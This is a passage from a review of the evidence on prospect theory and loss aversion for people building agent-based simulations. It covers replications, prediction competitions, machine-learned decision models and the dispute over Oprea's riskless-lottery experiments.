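In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. Everyone answered every problem, with amounts converted to current local money. Across all countries pooled, 16 of the 17 problems (94%) gave the original result. The argument for prospect theory rests on comparisons between pairs of problems, and 12 of the 13 comparisons also replicated. Within individual countries, 81% of the results for single problems replicated.

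In the new sample, 77% of the effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reversal of risk attitudes between gains and losses, which recurred in 73% of the tests. One pair of problems showed no reversal in most countries. Both problems offer a choice between a 20% chance of 4,000 and a 25% chance of 3,000, one with gains and the other with losses. In 1979, 65% of respondents preferred the larger, less likely gain. The new sample split 51 to 49 on both problems, so there was almost no preference to reverse. An agent with the 1992 parameters and no noise always chooses the larger gain, because its calculated value is about 15% higher.

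Ruggeri and colleagues also found that 91% of people's pairs of answers fitted prospect theory and 44% fitted expected utility. Chance alone would produce much of the 91%. Two problems with two options each have four possible combinations of answers. Expected utility typically allows two of them, and prospect theory allows those two and one more, so a person who tossed a coin for every answer would fit prospect theory 75% of the time.

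In *Replications will not help*, Nilsson, Juslin and a co-author accept that the patterns recur but deny that this supports prospect theory as an account of individual behaviour. They argue that choices between gambles largely measure skill with numbers rather than a stable attitude to risk, and that the patterns were strongest in the countries with the most education. Ruggeri and colleagues found no personal characteristic that consistently predicted choices, but they did not measure skill with numbers.

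Another of their objections is harder to answer. A typical person shows little more than half of the expected paradoxes. Suppose there are three paradoxes and each person shows two, with each third of the population missing a different one. Two thirds of people then show each paradox, so all three recur in every replication, even though nobody behaves as the whole theory implies. The replication is strong evidence about what majorities do but much weaker evidence about any one person, and a simulation needs a rule for each agent.

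### Completeness

A forecast of people's choices can never be perfect, because people who face the same gamble answer differently. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, therefore compare a theory's error with the smallest error that anyone could achieve from the same information:

$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}.$$

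$E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a crude guess. $E_{\text{best}}$ is the error of a table that predicts, for each gamble, the average answer other people gave to it. A theory that does no better than the crude guess scores 0%, and one that matches the table scores 100%. Cumulative prospect theory scored 95% at predicting the cash values people gave to gambles, compared with 24% for the best model of how people try to imitate random sequences.

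*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) points out that a theory can score highly because it is right or because its formula can fit almost anything. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) separated these explanations by testing the formula with parameters chosen before seeing the data. The data are the cash values that 179 people in Zurich gave in 2003 for 25 gambles over gains. Some versions of each rule used parameters fitted to other people in the same experiment. Others used parameters drawn from a distribution based on published estimates, or at random from the whole plausible range. The crude guess was the midpoint between a gamble's two prizes.

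| Rule | Typical miss, in francs | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer of other people | 7.9 | 100% |
| Prospect theory, fitted | 8.0 | 97% |
| Prospect theory, published parameters | 9.4 | 64% |
| Expected utility, fitted | 9.5 | 62% |
| Expected utility, published parameters | 9.8 | 52% |
| Expected value, no parameters | 9.9 | 49% |
| Midpoint guess | 11.6 | 0% |
| Prospect theory, random parameters | 13.0 | −50% |

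The typical miss is the square root of the average squared error. About a third of prospect theory's score depended on fitting the parameters to people in the same experiment. With random parameters, the formula did worse than a guess that ignores the odds. A modeller who copies parameters from the literature should therefore expect a score of 64%, not the 97% reached with fitted parameters.

Prospect theory with published parameters did worse on losses, scoring −29% when the same people valued 25 gambles with only losses, although the fitted version reached 98%. The fitted exponent for losses was 1.40, so each further unit of loss counted for more than the one before, the opposite of diminishing sensitivity. Einsiedler traces most of this to the two largest gambles, where people were more cautious than a power curve allows. Averaged over gains and losses, prospect theory with published parameters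 scored 17%, while a rule that values each gamble at its average payoff scored 44%.

This is one experiment, and two gambles account for much of the failure. It provides no evidence about $\lambda$, because no gamble mixed gains and losses. But it is reasonably close to what modellers do when they take an exponent and a weighting parameter from a review and apply them to households that face large losses.

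### Competitions on new problems

A simulated economy keeps producing options that no experimenter has offered to anyone, so predicting answers to new problems is a better test than Einsiedler's, which covers new people's answers to familiar gambles. Ido Erev and co-workers organised two open competitions to predict answers to new problems, in 2015 and 2018. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) describes the procedure. The organisers draw choice problems at random from a defined range, run an experiment, publish the results, and invite other researchers to build models. They then run a second experiment with newly drawn problems, and the model that predicts its results with the smallest squared error wins.

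*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports on competitions to predict people's choices. The 2015 competition used 150 problems. The 2018 competition added 60 to the published set and kept another 60 for the test. In some problems people got feedback on earlier choices, and in some they were not told the odds of one option. Twenty teams submitted models in 2018. The winner combined machine learning with a psychological model called BEAST, and a purely psychological variant of BEAST came second. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came 16th.

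BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools) has no value function and no decision weights. An agent that follows it compares two options in several steps.

1. Work out the difference between their average payoffs.
2. Imagine a handful of outcomes for each option and average them. Each time, the agent draws an outcome in one of four ways: from the stated odds, as if all outcomes were equally likely, by taking the worst outcome, or by noting only whether the outcome is a gain or a loss.
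3. Add the two differences and some random noise, and choose the option that comes out ahead.

Suppose an agent chooses between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000. If it imagines the worst outcome, it compares 3,000 with 0. If it treats the gamble's outcomes as equally likely, it compares 3,000 with an even chance of 4,000 or 0. Both comparisons favour the sure sum, so BEAST can produce some of the preference for certainty without decision weights.

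Plonsky and colleagues then compared the models on problems with stated odds and no feedback, the conditions for which prospect theory was designed. They fitted each version of prospect theory to 182 problems and used it to predict the share of people who would choose each option in 48 new ones. The last column gives the number of people whose choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does.

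| Model | Typical miss, in percentage points | Equivalent number of people |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 10 | 15.2 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with noise | 14 | 7.2 |
| Cumulative prospect theory without noise | 37 | 1.0 |

Adding noise to prospect theory improved predictions far more than replacing it with BEAST did. Without noise, every simulated person makes the same choice, whereas real groups almost always split. For a modeller estimating what share of households will buy something, the choice sensitivity $\phi$ deserves at least as much care as $\lambda$.

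Erev and colleagues believe that prospect theory lost because it assumes that people trust the odds they read. BEAST instead assumes that people doubt the description and fall back on whatever worked in situations that seemed similar. The competitions cannot establish this explanation, since a model can predict well for other reasons. The organisers had developed BEAST and published it as a baseline before the 2018 contest, which may help explain why all seven entries that combined machine learning with psychology used it. The comparison of errors on the 48 new problems, however, doesn't depend on who entered.

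Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the published version of the study, that the winning hybrid also predicted choices better than dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on much more data.

### A comparison that prospect theory won

In 2022 He, Analytis and Bhatia compared 58 models on 19 sets of choice data, and a version of cumulative prospect theory ranked first. They left out BEAST, which needs simulation, because they included only models with an explicit formula for the probability of each choice. In *Beyond analytic bounds* (2024), Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison with BEAST included. They dropped four data sets, three because the records mislabelled the problems and one because many people had answered the same problems twice, leaving 1,565 problems.

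Prospect theory still won the original test, in which each model is fitted to some of a person's answers and then used to predict that person's answers to new problems. A more adaptable version of BEAST, a competing model, came fifth on problems that mixed gains and losses and tenth on problems with gains only. It beat all 58 models on the only two sets of problems drawn entirely at random. Prospect theory had done best on problems that experimenters had written by hand, often to demonstrate a particular effect.

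The ranking also changed when the models were used to predict new people, whose choices they had not been given. On mixed problems, both versions of BEAST performed almost the same as prospect theory, with differences well within chance. On problems with gains only, the best predictor was salience theory, in which people pay most attention to the outcomes that contrast most.

The evidence favours prospect theory when a survey has measured each person's choices and the simulation follows those same people. It does not favour prospect theory for simulating people whose choices have not been measured and who face all kinds of problems. Few simulations have individual data on their agents.

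### The priority heuristic

Prospect theory requires an agent to transform every outcome and probability, multiply each outcome by its probability, and add up the results. In 2006 Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Hertwig proposed that people do none of these calculations. Under their priority heuristic, a person choosing between two gambles with gains compares them on one feature at a time and stops as soon as a feature decides the choice.

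1. Compare the smallest gains. If they differ by at least a tenth of the largest gain on offer, choose the gamble with the higher one.
2. Otherwise compare the probabilities of the smallest gains. If they differ by at least 10 percentage points, choose the gamble where the smallest gain is less likely.
3. Otherwise choose the gamble with the larger top prize.

For the sure 3,000 against an 80% chance of 4,000, the smallest gains are 3,000 and 0. They differ by more than 400, so the person takes the sure sum without considering the probabilities. For losses, the person compares the smallest losses in the same way and gambles, because the gamble's smallest loss is 0 and the sure loss is 3,000. Both predictions match the majority choices in 1979. The heuristic also explains why people buy lottery tickets. Between a sure 5 and a 0.1% chance of 5,000, the smallest gains differ by far less than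 500 and the probabilities of those gains by far less than 10 points, so the person chooses the gamble for its larger top prize.

The heuristic has no parameters to fit to each person, which would make it convenient in a simulation. But a person who decides on the smallest gain alone ignores the odds. The heuristic picks a sure 100 over a chance of 190 whether that chance is 55% or 95%. An agent with the 1992 value function and decision weights takes the sure 100 at 55% and the gamble at 95%.

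Problems like this one separate the two theories. In 2008 Glöckner and Betsch found that the heuristic predicted choices well when prospect theory made the same prediction and very poorly when the two disagreed. Decision times and the order in which people looked up information also conflicted with the heuristic. Its earlier success was therefore due in large part to problems on which the two theories agreed. In the comparison by Plonsky and colleagues, its predictions were typically off by 49 percentage points, about as accurate as predictions based on observing 0.6 of a person. Part of that error arises because the heuristic does not allow for noise in people's choices. Brandstätter and colleagues had also intended it for hard choices between gambles with similar average payoffs, and the competition used a wider range of problems.

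The evidence better supports the broader idea that people use a few simple rules. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, Seror (2026) tested eight rules, such as choosing the option whose most likely payoff is higher, or avoiding the one that a person might regret most. Two of them simply pick the option on the left or the right. For each person, he calculated how far a single rule or a few rules could account for all the choices, then simulated the same person's choices with fitted prospect theory and repeated the calculation. In the data from the 2018 competition, 61.5% of 686 people relied on a few rules more heavily than in the simulations.

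The pattern is real but small, and it depends on the data. On an index from 0 to 1, the rules added 0.028 to the score of the left and right rules alone. When Seror also allowed for chance in which problems each person faced, the 61.5% fell to 23%. In the data that Baillon and colleagues used to compare reference points, 14% of people relied on a few rules more than fitted prospect theory implied. That share fell to 1.4% when the model allowed each person a different reference rule. Much of the apparent use of simple rules may therefore reflect an ordinary value function with an unusual reference point.

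### Models learned from data

Researchers can let a program find a rule instead of writing one themselves. In 2021 Peterson, Bourgin and co-workers collected online workers' choices on more than 13,000 problems and trained neural networks on roughly 10,000 of the problems. They limited each network to the structure of a particular theory. One could learn any value function, another could learn any value function and any decision weights, and the least restricted could learn any relation between two gambles and a choice.

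The least restricted network predicted people's choices best. The traditional theories left much of the variation unexplained, even after the networks had found the best possible curves for them. According to *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology*, the resulting theory is a mixture of older ones, whose form and parameters depend on features of the gamble such as its largest payoff, its smallest payoff and the spread of its payoffs. An agent with one fixed exponent and one fixed weighting function can't reproduce this dependence on the gamble, whatever values the modeller chooses.

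However, online workers may not behave like people in a laboratory. Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained models on data from one group and tested them on data from the other. The figures are typical prediction errors, in percentage points, on problems the models had not seen in training.

| Model | Trained on | Laboratory choices | Online choices |
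|---|---|---|---|
| BEAST | Laboratory | 10 | 16 |
| Neural network | Laboratory | 7 | 17 |
| The same network with added noise | Laboratory | 12 | 12 |
| Neural network | Online | 14 | 11 |

Each network predicted choices well on the kind of data it was trained on and badly on the other kind. The online workers' choices were closer to an even split, even when one option was better in every respect. Thomas and colleagues therefore assumed that some online workers guess and that the rest choose more erratically, and this assumption accounted for more than half of the gap. A modeller who estimates $\phi$ from online choices will probably get agents that are too erratic, and a bigger sample from the same website won't correct this.

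In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and co-workers built Centaur by further training a large open language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and over 10 million choices. The training data included the problems from the 2018 competition and those from Peterson and co-workers. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than the specialised psychological model in nearly every experiment, and it stayed accurate on several kinds of task it was not trained on. The psychologist Clemens Stachl called the methodology "extremely solid" in heise online's *Study*.

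Critics doubt that Centaur can stand in for people. Jeffrey Bowers and co-workers pointed out that it can do things no human can, such as recalling very long strings of digits. Centaur earned its scores by predicting a person's next choice from that person's real earlier choices, but in a simulation it must continue from its own. Sabrina Namazova and co-workers ran it this way and found that its behaviour diverged systematically from people's, which is a more serious problem for simulations than the first.

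Similarly, when choices depend on other people's decisions, a neural network can predict them better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (2025) reports this result for more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 two-player games.

### Whether decision weights depend on rank

The 1992 version of the theory gives an outcome more weight if it is the best or worst on offer. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested this directly with three-prize gambles. They raised one prize and found how far they had to cut the lowest prize to leave a person exactly as satisfied as before. They then lowered the third prize, which was the same in both versions of the gamble, from above the raised prize to below it.

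Suppose the shared prize has a probability of 0.4 and the other two have 0.3 each. With the 1992 weighting function for gains, the raised prize has a weight of 0.16 when it ranks second and 0.32 when it ranks first, while the lowest prize keeps a weight of 0.47. With a linear value function, an agent will give up about 35 cents of the lowest prize for each extra dollar on the raised prize when the raised prize ranks second, and 68 cents when it ranks first. People's answers hardly changed with the ranking. Bernheim and Sprenger also showed that people do distort probabilities, so a nearly linear weighting function can't explain the result.

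One alternative is the 1979 version of prospect theory, in which probability weights don't depend on how the outcomes rank. It implies that people will choose dominated options, but Bernheim and Sprenger found that people don't do so in the way it predicts. They suggested that people also dislike options with many different outcomes.

Abdellaoui, Li, Wakker and Wu replied that the experiment had measured shortcuts instead of preferences, and that earlier tests which avoided shortcuts had confirmed the role of rank. The objection is plausible because both gambles had the same third prize at the same odds, so participants could ignore it. But people may take the same shortcut outside the laboratory. In 2022, Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger also reported that the result was robust in further tests.

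The dispute makes no difference to a household that faces a single possible flood, because a single loss can't change rank. It matters for shares and harvests, which have many possible outcomes. Neither alternative is easy to program, because each makes a share's score depend on how finely the modeller divides its price range. The cumulative version's scores converge as the divisions get finer, which is a good practical reason to keep it even if its psychology is wrong.

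### The average person and one person

One gamble in the Zurich experiment offered a 95% chance of 20 francs and otherwise nothing. An agent with the 1992 parameters values it at 15.4 francs, and the 179 participants valued it at 15.2 on average. But their answers ranged from 1 to 20 francs, with a standard deviation of 4.3. Giving every agent the 1992 parameters therefore predicts the average valuation of this gamble almost exactly, but gets nearly every individual's valuation wrong.

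A simulation can match a total even when none of its agents resembles a real person. When Einsiedler drew prospect-theory parameters at random, the individual draws predicted worse than the midpoint guess, but the average of all their predictions had a completeness of 81%.

Einsiedler also measured how well each version reproduced the whole spread of people's answers. A single prospect-theory rule fitted to everyone scored 29%, and a fitted population with varying parameters scored 89%. A population containing only the types of people found in two other experiments scored 70%. In those experiments, about a fifth of people treated probabilities almost at face value and the rest distorted them. Expected utility scored only 19% even with a fitted population, because it can't produce answers as varied as people's.

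Random error can close much of the gap. With a moderate amount of it, the single rule rose from 29% to 71%, and with more it reached 90%, close to the 94% of the varied population under the same conditions. Data on one gamble at a time can't be used to tell whether people differ from one another or choose erratically, but the two lead to different results in a simulation that runs for years. If 30% of households accept a risky investment each year because of random error, only 3% will have never accepted one after ten years. If the cause is lasting differences between households, 70% will never have accepted one, and the gains and losses will accumulate among the other 30%. To identify the cause, a modeller needs data on repeated choices by the same people.

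### Odds that agents learn from experience

In nearly all the experiments that support prospect theory, people read the odds. Simulated investors and farmers often have to infer them from past prices and harvests, and people who learn the odds this way choose differently. In 2004 Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev offered students a sure 3 points or an 80% chance of 4. Among those who read the odds, 36% took the gamble, compared with 88% of those who learned the odds by drawing sample outcomes from each option.

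Small samples can explain most of the difference. Someone who draws five outcomes from the gamble sees no zeros 33% of the time and exactly one zero 41% of the time. The sample average is above 3 in both cases, so a person who picks the option with the better sample average will gamble about 74% of the time. Small samples often contain no rare outcomes, so people who learn from experience tend to act as if they give rare events too little weight, while people who read the odds give them too much.

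Plonsky and colleagues note that feedback changes behaviour even when people already know the odds. Choices also become steadier with repetition, and Plonsky argues that these later choices are easier to forecast than first choices, which are often idiosyncratic. Simulations usually involve repeated choice, which favours prediction, but nobody estimated the 1992 parameters under those conditions.

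The difference can reverse the result of a simulation. In the earlier flood example, a household that knows the yearly flood risk is 1% will pay up to 321 a year for a barrier, so if barriers cost 250, every household buys one. Now suppose households instead estimate the risk from the last ten years. In the 90% of neighbourhoods that had no flood, the estimate is zero, so the decision weight is zero and nobody buys. Where there was one flood, households put the risk at 10% and will pay up to 1,730. Asking neighbours doesn't improve the estimate, because they have lived through the same ten years.

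## Whether loss aversion is a preference, an error or a product of the test

A modeller can use the value function to predict choices without knowing why people make them. The reason matters when the simulation covers conditions nobody has measured, or when the modeller asks whether a policy makes the agents better off. If people dislike losses, they will probably dislike them in the housing market as well as in the laboratory, and a policy that exposes them to losses harms them. If they turn down good bets because they misjudge them, or because a researcher showed them an odd selection of bets, the same $\lambda$ may not apply elsewhere.

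Suppose a policy enrols every household in an investment with the payoffs of Samuelson's bet, an even chance of gaining 200 or losing 100. Each household gains 50 on average, but an agent with the 1992 value function and no probability weighting scores the investment at −11.8. A modeller who adds up scores will report that the policy hurts every household, while one who adds up money will report an average gain of 50. Both modellers predict that households would refuse the investment if given a choice, so a record of refusals can't show which total to report.

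### Evidence that people really do dislike losses more

Mrkva, Johnson, Gächter and Herrmann (2020) tested loss aversion in five samples totaling 17,720 people. People with more knowledge or experience of a subject were less loss averse, but even the most knowledgeable were loss averse on average. Car buyers who knew a lot about one feature, such as fuel economy, were less loss averse about that feature but not about features they knew little about. Loss aversion also appeared for small sums of money.

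This is good evidence that loss aversion exists outside a handful of student experiments. It is weaker evidence that loss aversion is a fixed personal trait, because a trait should not depend on how much a car buyer knows about fuel economy. Mrkva and co-workers concluded that people partly construct such preferences when they need them. In the San Diego experiment, estimates of $\lambda$ from gambles barely correlated with estimates from work, which also suggests that loss aversion is not a fixed trait. A simulated farmer might therefore need a low $\lambda$ for crops and a higher one for an unfamiliar insurance contract.

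A large sample also reduces only chance error. The representative American survey by Chapman and colleagues, which used real money too, found that most people gave gains more weight than losses. The two results are hard to reconcile if $\lambda$ is a stable quantity that any reasonable test will measure.

### Evidence against a general rule

In *The case against loss aversion*, Collins discusses a 2018 review in which David Gal and Derek Rucker concluded that losses do not, on balance, affect people more than gains. They accepted that losses sometimes matter more, but argued that researchers had turned this into a general principle without enough support.

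Much of the apparent support for loss aversion may come from inertia. Gal argued in 2006 that someone who turns down an even bet may just prefer to leave things as they are. Walasek and Stewart note in *How to Make Loss Aversion Disappear and Reverse* (2014) that loss aversion shrinks when experimenters offer the same bet as a choice between the gamble and zero, instead of asking people to accept or reject it.

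Inertia and loss aversion have opposite effects on someone who already owns a risky asset. The trader with 10 shares in the earlier example scores holding at −16.8 and selling at 0, so loss aversion leads the trader to sell, whereas inertia would lead them to keep the shares. A modeller who estimates $\lambda$ from refused bets and applies it to traders who already hold shares could get the direction of trade wrong.

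Inertia can't easily explain everything. If people wanted a fixed reward for the bother of accepting a bet, they would ask for the same surplus over the possible loss at every stake. The students in the 1992 experiment wanted a gain of 61 to risk 25 and a gain of 280 to risk 150, so the surplus rose from 36 to 130. The gains they required look much more like a multiple of the loss than the loss plus a fixed amount.

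Loss aversion may also depend on the size of the loss. Collins, in *Kahneman and Tversky's "debatable" loss aversion assumption*, discusses Eldad Yechiam's 2019 review of early studies on how people value gains and losses. Yechiam found that people in those studies gave extra weight to very large losses but often not to smaller ones, and that later writers had cited some of the studies as evidence for loss aversion when the studies hadn't found it. On this view, a modeller should not take a $\lambda$ estimated from farmers who risk a year's income and apply it to a trader's daily price changes. The 1992 students again fit this pattern poorly, since the multiple they asked for fell as the loss grew, but their largest loss was a hypothetical 150 dollars.

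Mrkva and co-workers reported loss aversion for small sums, and critics replied that the method favoured that result. *Revise the Belief in Loss Aversion* (2019) argues similarly that most studies assumed loss aversion instead of testing it, and that brain-imaging experiments often offered gains up to twice as large as the losses. Experimenters can test directly whether that choice of bets affects the result.

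### Changing the bets on offer

In 2007 Tom, Fox, Trepel and Poldrack asked people to accept or reject 50/50 bets with gains of up to 40 dollars and losses of up to 20. The median $\lambda$ was 1.93. Walasek and Stewart suspected, based on a theory called decision by sampling, that these ranges had produced the figure. The theory assumes that people have no fixed value function. The value of an amount is the share of remembered amounts that it exceeds. If the remembered amounts are 5, 10, 20, 25 and 50, then 12 exceeds two of the five and has a value of 0.4.

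*Context-Dependent Sensitivity to Losses* (Walasek and Stewart, 2019) gives the example of a bet to win or lose 17 dollars. If gains run evenly from 0 to 40 dollars and losses from 0 to 20, a gain of 17 is about 43% of the way up its range and a loss of 17 is 85% of the way up its own, so the loss counts twice as much. If the ranges are swapped, the gain counts twice as much as the loss.

In the 2014 experiments, Walasek and Stewart gave different people different ranges and estimated $\lambda$ for each person. The first two experiments were online, with 64 hypothetical bets per person. The laboratory version used 256 bets and paid out one randomly chosen bet at a tenth of its amounts, if the person had accepted it. The table gives the median $\lambda$.

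| Experiment | Gains to 40, losses to 20 | Both to 20 | Both to 40 | Gains to 20, losses to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online, 323 people | 1.79 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.88 |
| Online repeat, 382 people | 1.59 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Laboratory, 82 people | 1.81 | Not tested | 1.23 | 0.93 |

Another online experiment raised the maximum from 40 to 60. $\lambda$ rose to 2.28 when gains went up to 60, but it was 1.01 when losses did, although the theory predicts a value well below 1 in that case. Walasek and Stewart suggest that people who faced so many terrible bets may have rejected most of them or changed how they decided.

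The theory may also explain loss aversion in ordinary life. Bank accounts have many small payments out and fewer small payments in. Suppose a household remembers payments of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 400, and receipts of 50, 300 and 1,000. A loss of 100 is larger than five of the six payments and a gain of 100 is larger than one of the three receipts, so the loss counts two and a half times as much. If this is right, a simulated employer that switched from monthly to daily wages would make households less loss averse, because they would remember many more small receipts. An agent with a fixed $\lambda$ would not show this change. *Losing my loss aversion* (Rakow, Cheung and Restelli, 2020) also examines how past and current surroundings affect the weight of losses.

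### The objection to the range experiments

In *No Evidence for Loss Aversion Disappearance and Reversal in Walasek and Stewart*, André and de Langhe (2021) objected that each group's $\lambda$ came from a different set of bets. When they used only the bets that all groups had seen, the differences in $\lambda$ disappeared.

A curved value function is enough to show why different bets can mislead. Walasek and Stewart fitted a straight line on each side of zero. Suppose a person has no loss aversion and an exponent of 0.67, the average for gains in later studies. The curve is flatter at higher amounts, so a line fitted to gains of up to 40 is less steep than one fitted to losses of up to 20. The ratio of the slopes, which the researcher reads as $\lambda$, is about

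$$2^{1 - 0.67} = 1.26.$$

With the ranges swapped it is 0.80. Curvature could therefore account for all of the reversal in the table, where the lowest value is 0.81, but it accounts for less than half of the loss aversion in the first column.

In their reply, *Acceptance of Mixed Gambles Is Sensitive to the Range of Gains*, Walasek, Mullett and Stewart agreed with the objection to comparing $\lambda$ across groups. But when they counted how often people accepted the bets that the groups had in common, without fitting any formula, they found large differences between groups in the direction that decision by sampling predicts. People turned down more of these bets when the other bets offered larger gains, and accepted more when the other bets carried larger losses.

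The count is also ambiguous, because people might weigh losses differently or become more or less willing to gamble. The reply concedes that accept-or-reject answers can't separate these reliably. In *How (Not) to Test Theory With Data*, André and de Langhe continued to dispute the link between decision by sampling and loss aversion. The evidence that context affects choices is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it changes the weight of losses.

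The reply also includes a result that should worry anyone who gives agents individual values of $\lambda$. Walasek and co-workers used a large published set of choices to estimate each person's $\lambda$ twice, once from a random half of the choices and once from the other half, and ranked people by each estimate. Someone in the middle of the first ranking could be among the least or the most loss averse in the second. Inconsistent answers explained some of this scatter, but the different bets in the two halves added much more.

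If a person's estimated $\lambda$ depends on which half of the bets the researcher uses, it is a poor guide to how that person will behave in a simulated economy. Better tests may reduce the problem. Chapman and colleagues chose each question based on the person's earlier answers, and their estimates still correlated at 0.38 after six months.

### Bets with the risk removed

Loss aversion could also come from the difficulty of working out what a bet is worth. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, tested this by removing the risk but keeping the difficulty. People valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes with 25 dollars each and 10 empty ones. In the lottery version, the computer opened one box at random and paid what it contained. In the riskless version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, it paid the average of all 100 boxes, here 22.50 dollars.

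The copy is worth exactly 22.50 whatever a person's attitude to risk. But people overvalued copies with few full boxes and undervalued copies with many, and did the reverse for losses. This is the same fourfold pattern of risk attitudes that the 1992 decision weights describe. By Oprea's measure, the pattern was 97% as strong in the copies as in the lotteries.

Oprea measured loss aversion by offering a choice between nothing and an even bet to lose 10 dollars or win a larger sum, which rose in steps of 2 dollars. The riskless copy of each bet paid its expected value for certain, which is 3 dollars when the possible win is 16. Many people still chose nothing, giving up 3 dollars to avoid a loss that couldn't happen. The estimates of $\lambda$ ranged from 1.5 to nearly 2 for the real bets, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the copies.

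In the main experiment, 184 online participants valued both the lotteries and the copies. Those whose valuations of the copies were furthest from the average payoff also tended to be furthest from it in the lotteries, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14% showed the usual pattern in lotteries but not in copies. The pattern was stronger among people who answered quickly, answered a repeated task inconsistently, or did badly on a short reasoning test. Oprea concluded that much of what prospect theory describes is a set of mental shortcuts, and that policymakers should not treat it as what people really want.

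Oprea did not claim that nobody dislikes losses. In a version with university students and five times the payment, loss aversion was 54% as strong in the riskless copies of the bets as in the bets themselves. The remainder could reflect a real dislike of losses or the added difficulty of thinking about risk. When Oprea replaced the list of choices with another standard method of eliciting values, the answers changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk.

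### Did the participants understand?

Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed the data and blamed the results on a confusing design. *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper* (Wu, 2025) reports that 75% of the participants made mistakes on the comprehension questions. The other 25% largely valued the copies at their average payoff and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

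Simonsohn's post on Data Colada, a blog about research methods, reports further signs of confusion. Some 21% of participants valued a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of the same prize, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Sohn's *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (2025) reports a separate test in which 55% of people gave 90 boxes of $25 a lower value than 10 such boxes. People who ranked the boxes sensibly gave values much closer to the true average.

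Careless answers can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Someone who always picks the middle of a scale from 0 to 25 dollars will value every gamble at 12.50. That is far too much for a 10% chance of 25 dollars, worth 2.50 on average, and far too little for a 90% chance, worth 22.50. If people do this in both the lotteries and the copies, their errors in the two will also be correlated.

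Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, replied that the questions were meant to teach people the rules, and that nobody could continue without answering correctly. On the copies, the error rate fell by more than half between the first and last question about the payment rule. Only 10% of people gave answers consistent with mistaking a copy for a lottery on every relevant question. Among people who made no mistakes on the questions, the average valuation of the copies still departed from the true value in the direction expected under prospect theory, and a person's errors in valuing copies predicted their errors in valuing lotteries.

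The critics reported medians and Oprea reported means, and both can be right. Suppose 60 people in 100 value a copy worth 2.50 correctly and the other 40 value it at 12.50. The median is 2.50 and the mean is 6.50. This would mean that most people understand the copy and a large minority makes errors in one direction. Oprea reports that about 75% of errors go in that direction, but people who answered near the middle of the scale would also err mostly in that direction.

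Part of the disagreement is over what to call these errors. The critics call them measurement error, but Oprea, in *Reply to Data Colada [124]*, says that such shortcuts are what he set out to measure. A modeller needs to know where the errors come from. A household buying flood insurance doesn't fill in a list of prices, so an error caused by the list would not affect its decision, but an error caused by the difficulty of weighing a premium against a rare flood would.

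Choices between two options avoid the list, but their results conflict. Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between copies almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. The Data Colada post reports one by Wu in which people took more risks with unlikely gains than with likely ones when choosing between lotteries, but not when choosing between copies.

Peter Wakker, an economist who has written a textbook on prospect theory, raised a different objection in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (2025). He accepts that the pattern can appear without risk but denies that this counts against the theory. Kahneman and Tversky had written in 1979 that departures from expected utility "must lead to normatively unacceptable consequences", and had based the shape of the value function on general features of perception and on earlier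 work with riskless gains and losses. Wakker thinks complexity helps to explain probability weighting and loss aversion but doesn't replace them.

Wakker's point is sound for prediction. If people turn down a bet, a simulated agent should too, whether the cause is fear of losing or a mistake in arithmetic. But the point does not support counting $\lambda$ in welfare, and Wakker and Oprea largely agree on this because both regard the pattern as irrational.

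### Detecting choices that could be better

To decide whether to count $\lambda$ in welfare, we need a way to recognise mistakes. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, call a choice improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the person's goals and a perfect ability to choose would pick differently. They tested three ways of detecting such choices on more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. One of them, Oprea's, looks for the same pattern in a task where it must be a mistake.

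Their lotteries had no losses, so the results bear on loss aversion only indirectly. People chose between a sure amount and a chance of 30 dollars, and the sure amount was a dollar above or below the gamble's average payoff. Anyone who cared only about the average would take the sure amount half the time, but people took it 76% of the time. In the riskless version, both options paid a fixed amount, but one was written as a calculation, such as 0.8 × 30. People chose the plain number 64% of the time, though it was the larger amount only half the time. By Oprea's method, this similarity would suggest that the caution about real gambles is also a mistake.

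The researchers then made some people write down what every option paid before choosing. Errors in the riskless tasks fell from 24% to 11%, and choices in those tasks looked much less like choices between real gambles, about which people were as cautious as before. The resemblance also weakened when a red box on the screen stated that the task involved no risk. Bernheim and colleagues conclude that people had mostly mistaken the riskless tasks for risky ones. This is the strongest evidence so far against inferring that the same error causes similar choices in both kinds of task.

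The other two methods have problems too. Checking whether people understand the options missed about a quarter of the plainly wrong choices. Asking people how confident they felt gave the opposite result to Oprea's method, because people were less confident when they took the gamble. For half of the risky choices that people were unsure about, the main reason they gave for being unsure was that the option they had chosen was risky. People can therefore report low confidence because they are nervous about the result, even when they know exactly what they want.

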